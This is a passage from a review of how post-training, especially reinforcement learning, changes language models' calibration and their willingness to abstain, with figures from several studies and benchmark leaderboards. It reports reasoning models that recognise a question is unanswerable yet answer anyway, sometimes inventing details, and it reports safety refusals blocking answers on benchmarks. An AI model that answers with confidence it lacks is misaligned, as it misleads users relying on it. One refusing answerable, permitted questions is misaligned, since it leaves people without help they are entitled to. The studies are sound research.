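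Abstention also changes the ECE. If the model had declined the two questions in the last row, the ECE would be 0.125, even though its confidence in each remaining answer would be unchanged. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage.

### Token probabilities after post-training

The first evidence that reinforcement learning disturbs calibration came from models trained on human preferences. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied the probabilities that Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters assigned to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. The largest pretrained models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. After RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, the models looked badly miscalibrated.

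Raising the temperature to 2.5 after RLHF largely restored calibration on three different tests. Setting the temperature to T divides the logarithm of each option's probability by T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so a T above 1 makes the model less sure without changing which option it prefers. With two options, a model that was 75% sure before RLHF would look 94% sure if training multiplied its log-odds by 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring it back to 75%. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF had probably exaggerated the models' confidence without much changing how their answers ranked by confidence.

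The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty may explain why a single temperature could be enough. The formula adds (r₁ − r₂)/β to the reference model's log-odds between two responses. Suppose the reward model tends to favor the responses the reference model already favored, so that r₁ − r₂ is k times those log-odds. The new log-odds are then 1 + k/β times the old ones, and a temperature of 1 + k/β exactly reverses the change. A temperature of 2.5 would mean that k/β is 1.5. Halving β would raise the required temperature to 4, so a weaker KL penalty would make the model more overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues did not vary β, and they warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

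They also showed that a pretrained model can learn to judge its own knowledge. They trained the 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, its predictions separated the questions it could answer from the others with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC was 0.69 on writing Python functions, which that training did not include.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. However, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

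Neither study counted abstentions, because both required the model to choose a letter. The temperature correction also doesn't help a user who reads only the text of the answer.

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B during RLVR with standard GRPO on competition mathematics. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer. Their measure of overconfidence, the ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure cannot be smaller than average confidence minus accuracy, so the final values of 0.98 and 0.362 would require an accuracy of at least 62%. In their main results, however, this kind of training reached 40% or less on AIME. The two values probably come from different measurements, and the upward trend in each is more trustworthy than the size of the gap between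 confidence and accuracy.

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into the objective, because the policy with the highest accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But any policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses is also optimal, so the objective allows that certainty without requiring it. On a training question, the certainty would be justified because the response is correct. It becomes harmful when the model is equally certain on new questions.

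### A tax on saying "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured abstention directly in four models they trained with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They told the models to write "I don't know" when they did not know the answer.

After training, the models rarely abstained on questions without an answer. On unanswerable word problems from the UMWP dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models abstained at most 1% of the time after training.

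To fix this, Song and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition ambiguous. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows results after ordinary training and after training with 10% unanswerable problems.

| | UMWP: abstained | SelfAware: abstained | GSM8K: correct | AMC 2023: correct |
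|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The remedy worked for the three larger models. The smallest model needed a share of 30%, possibly because it so rarely wrote "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce.

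The share of unanswerable problems acts like a wrong-answer penalty. Let u be that share, and imagine a model that cannot tell which problems are unanswerable. Abstaining earns u on average and attempting earns (1 − u)q, where q is its chance of being right on an answerable problem. Attempting pays more when

q > u/(1 − u)

The threshold is 0.11 when 10% of the problems are unanswerable and 0.43 when 30% are. At 50%, it is 1, and attempting never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Models that can recognize the unanswerable problems avoid this trade-off, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its accuracy at every share of unanswerable problems tested. Others lost accuracy as the share grew. When it rose from 0% to 50%, average accuracy on answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

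In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems were not properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded abstention on a problem the model could have solved. The paper doesn't report how much of the lost accuracy came from abstentions and how much from errors. It would be much less harmful if Qwen2.5-7B abstained on the AMC problems it stopped getting right than if it answered them wrongly.

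Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because abstention carried over to SelfAware, a set of factual questions. But they tested only unanswerable questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens live, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The evidence for mathematics is better, because accuracy on GSM8K shows that the models still answered ordinary problems.

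### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It also adapted GSM8K and two other tests by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

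Larger models abstained barely better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models (a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and the 32-billion-parameter s1.1) abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were trained from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one mathematics dataset and fell on another.

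The developers of both reasoning models made them by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that stronger models had generated. No reward, baseline or KL penalty acted on them directly, so this result, often taken as evidence about reinforcement learning, is at most indirect evidence. The models may have learned a reluctance to abstain that reinforcement learning had produced in the stronger models, or the example solutions may have contained few abstentions.

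In a second experiment in the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each stage of Tülu 3's post-training, using the model copies its developers had released. Abstention improved in most categories during supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs, then fell during the last stage, which used PPO with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction following. They found consistent results with the 70-billion-parameter version. The early improvement did not extend to questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples contained few such questions.

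The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then answered anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing details. Their final answers expressed doubt less often than their reasoning did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions.

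### Current models on questions that have answers

Testing whether a model knows the limits of its own knowledge requires answerable questions that many models get wrong. A question with a missing fact doesn't test this, because no one can answer it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 difficult but answerable questions for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without tools, with a prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

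The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the ternary reward with a penalty of 1. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The hallucination rate differs from the error rate among attempts because its denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to get fully right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest in 2025, and GPT-5 had 81%. Yet Haiku got so few questions right that about 58% of its answers graded right or wrong were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Haiku declined far more questions, but the answers it gave were no more reliable.

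The next table shows the full split of answers, reconstructed from the published scores. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the index, and the remainder combines abstentions with partly correct answers. The first four rows come from Jackson and colleagues. The later rows use Artificial Analysis leaderboards: an early one for Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, another for its index and GPT-5.5's scores, and later ones for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The last row is from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that drops questions most models had come to answer correctly.

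| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 28% |
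| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

The best index rose from 13 in November 2025 to 67 a year later, even though most models score lower on the revised test.

Much of the gain came from higher accuracy, and some from more frequent abstention. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in November 2025, scored 13 on the index mainly because of its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33 with nearly the same accuracy (55%, against 56%), so abstentions or partly correct answers replaced wrong answers on about a fifth of all questions.

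OpenAI's models seem to have changed in the same direction. GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 on the older version. It was not among the three most accurate settings, so its accuracy was at most 65%. It therefore answered at most 21% of questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5.

The index can also stay the same while coverage changes. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 43. Fable 5.1 got about 2 points more right and 2 points more wrong, which cancel out when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Fable 5.1 would be slightly worse for a user who minds errors more than that, though differences this small could come from rounding.

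Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious than Fable 5.2. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that its 4.2% hallucination rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly on the revised test. Fable 5.2's rate, by the same definition, is about 57%, because it usually answers even when it doesn't know.

Carbon's accuracy must be between 45% and about 65%, since a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three, which all belong to settings of Fable 5.2. Carbon therefore answered only about 2% of questions wrongly, but it gave no fully correct answer on at least a third. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Carbon becomes better once a wrong answer does between 1.3 and 3.5 times as much harm, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. Legal research is probably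 past that point. Voss cites a public tracker that had recorded 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026.

On its own, the hallucination rate is no better than the index. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older version, 1%. With only about a billion parameters, it is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it presumably declined nearly every question.

Safety refusals make the Fable models' scores harder to interpret. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. In tests by the firm Vals AI, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. Because these refusals come from safeguards, the model may well know the answers. Artificial Analysis lets a second model answer when Fable refuses, which avoids counting the refusals as honest abstentions,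 but the resulting score measures the two models together.

### Which part of training caused the change

These comparisons differ in how much changed between models. At one extreme, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are separate releases, and Google could have changed the reward, the training questions, the supervised fine-tuning examples, or all of these. Developers seldom publish the baseline, normalization or β used for released models, so the AA-Omniscience results show only that some current models abstain much more than their predecessors.

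The comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training covers almost as many changes at once. OpenAI combined human preferences with rule-based rewards, some of which discouraged the model from refusing permitted requests. Any of these could have affected its calibration, and so could a tendency to score hedged answers lower, which researchers have found in other reward models.

Kadavath and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and the Tülu 3 experiment each start from a known model and examine a particular kind of training. Together they show that reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness can reduce abstention and raise confidence. But the questions and prompts used in training can also affect the results. In the study by Song and colleagues, every question in the ordinary training set had an answer, so abstaining never earned a reward, and the models learned to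 abstain less even on unanswerable questions.

These studies show that abstention can fall without division by a group's standard deviation, as the earlier formulas for binary rewards predict. It fell in both Tülu 3 and the study by Song and colleagues, which used PPO and so did not divide by the group's standard deviation. It also fell when Wei and colleagues trained with a binary reward and standard GRPO, which does divide by it.

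Song and colleagues' comparison of training with and without unanswerable problems is better controlled, because they kept the algorithm the same while changing the questions and therefore the reward for abstaining. Abstention on UMWP jumped from 8% to 85%, which is good evidence that the training mix and its rewards matter a great deal. They did not vary the baseline or the KL penalty, so the result provides no evidence about either.

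Models seem to favor concrete answers even before reinforcement learning, which would explain part of their reluctance to abstain. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the answer options with "none of the above", even their largest pretrained model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Choosing that option differs from abstaining, though, since it can be the correct answer.

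The wording of a test can affect how often a model abstains as much as its training does. For example, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit. Abstention rates from AA-Omniscience, whose prompt encourages admitting ignorance, therefore can't be compared directly with rates from tests that lack such a prompt.

Only experiments that change one setting at a time can isolate the effect of each step between reward and update. Bereket and Leskovec ran such experiments on the division by the standard deviation, as did He and colleagues, and both groups found that the division did harm. Che and colleagues derived the effects of the division and the KL penalty. All of this evidence comes from theory, simulations or models far smaller than those at the top of the AA-Omniscience ranking.

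Outsiders can't infer these settings from a released model's behavior either. If a model's abstention rate barely changes with the stated penalty, normalization may have removed the penalty's effect during training, or the model may never have trained on questions that stated one.
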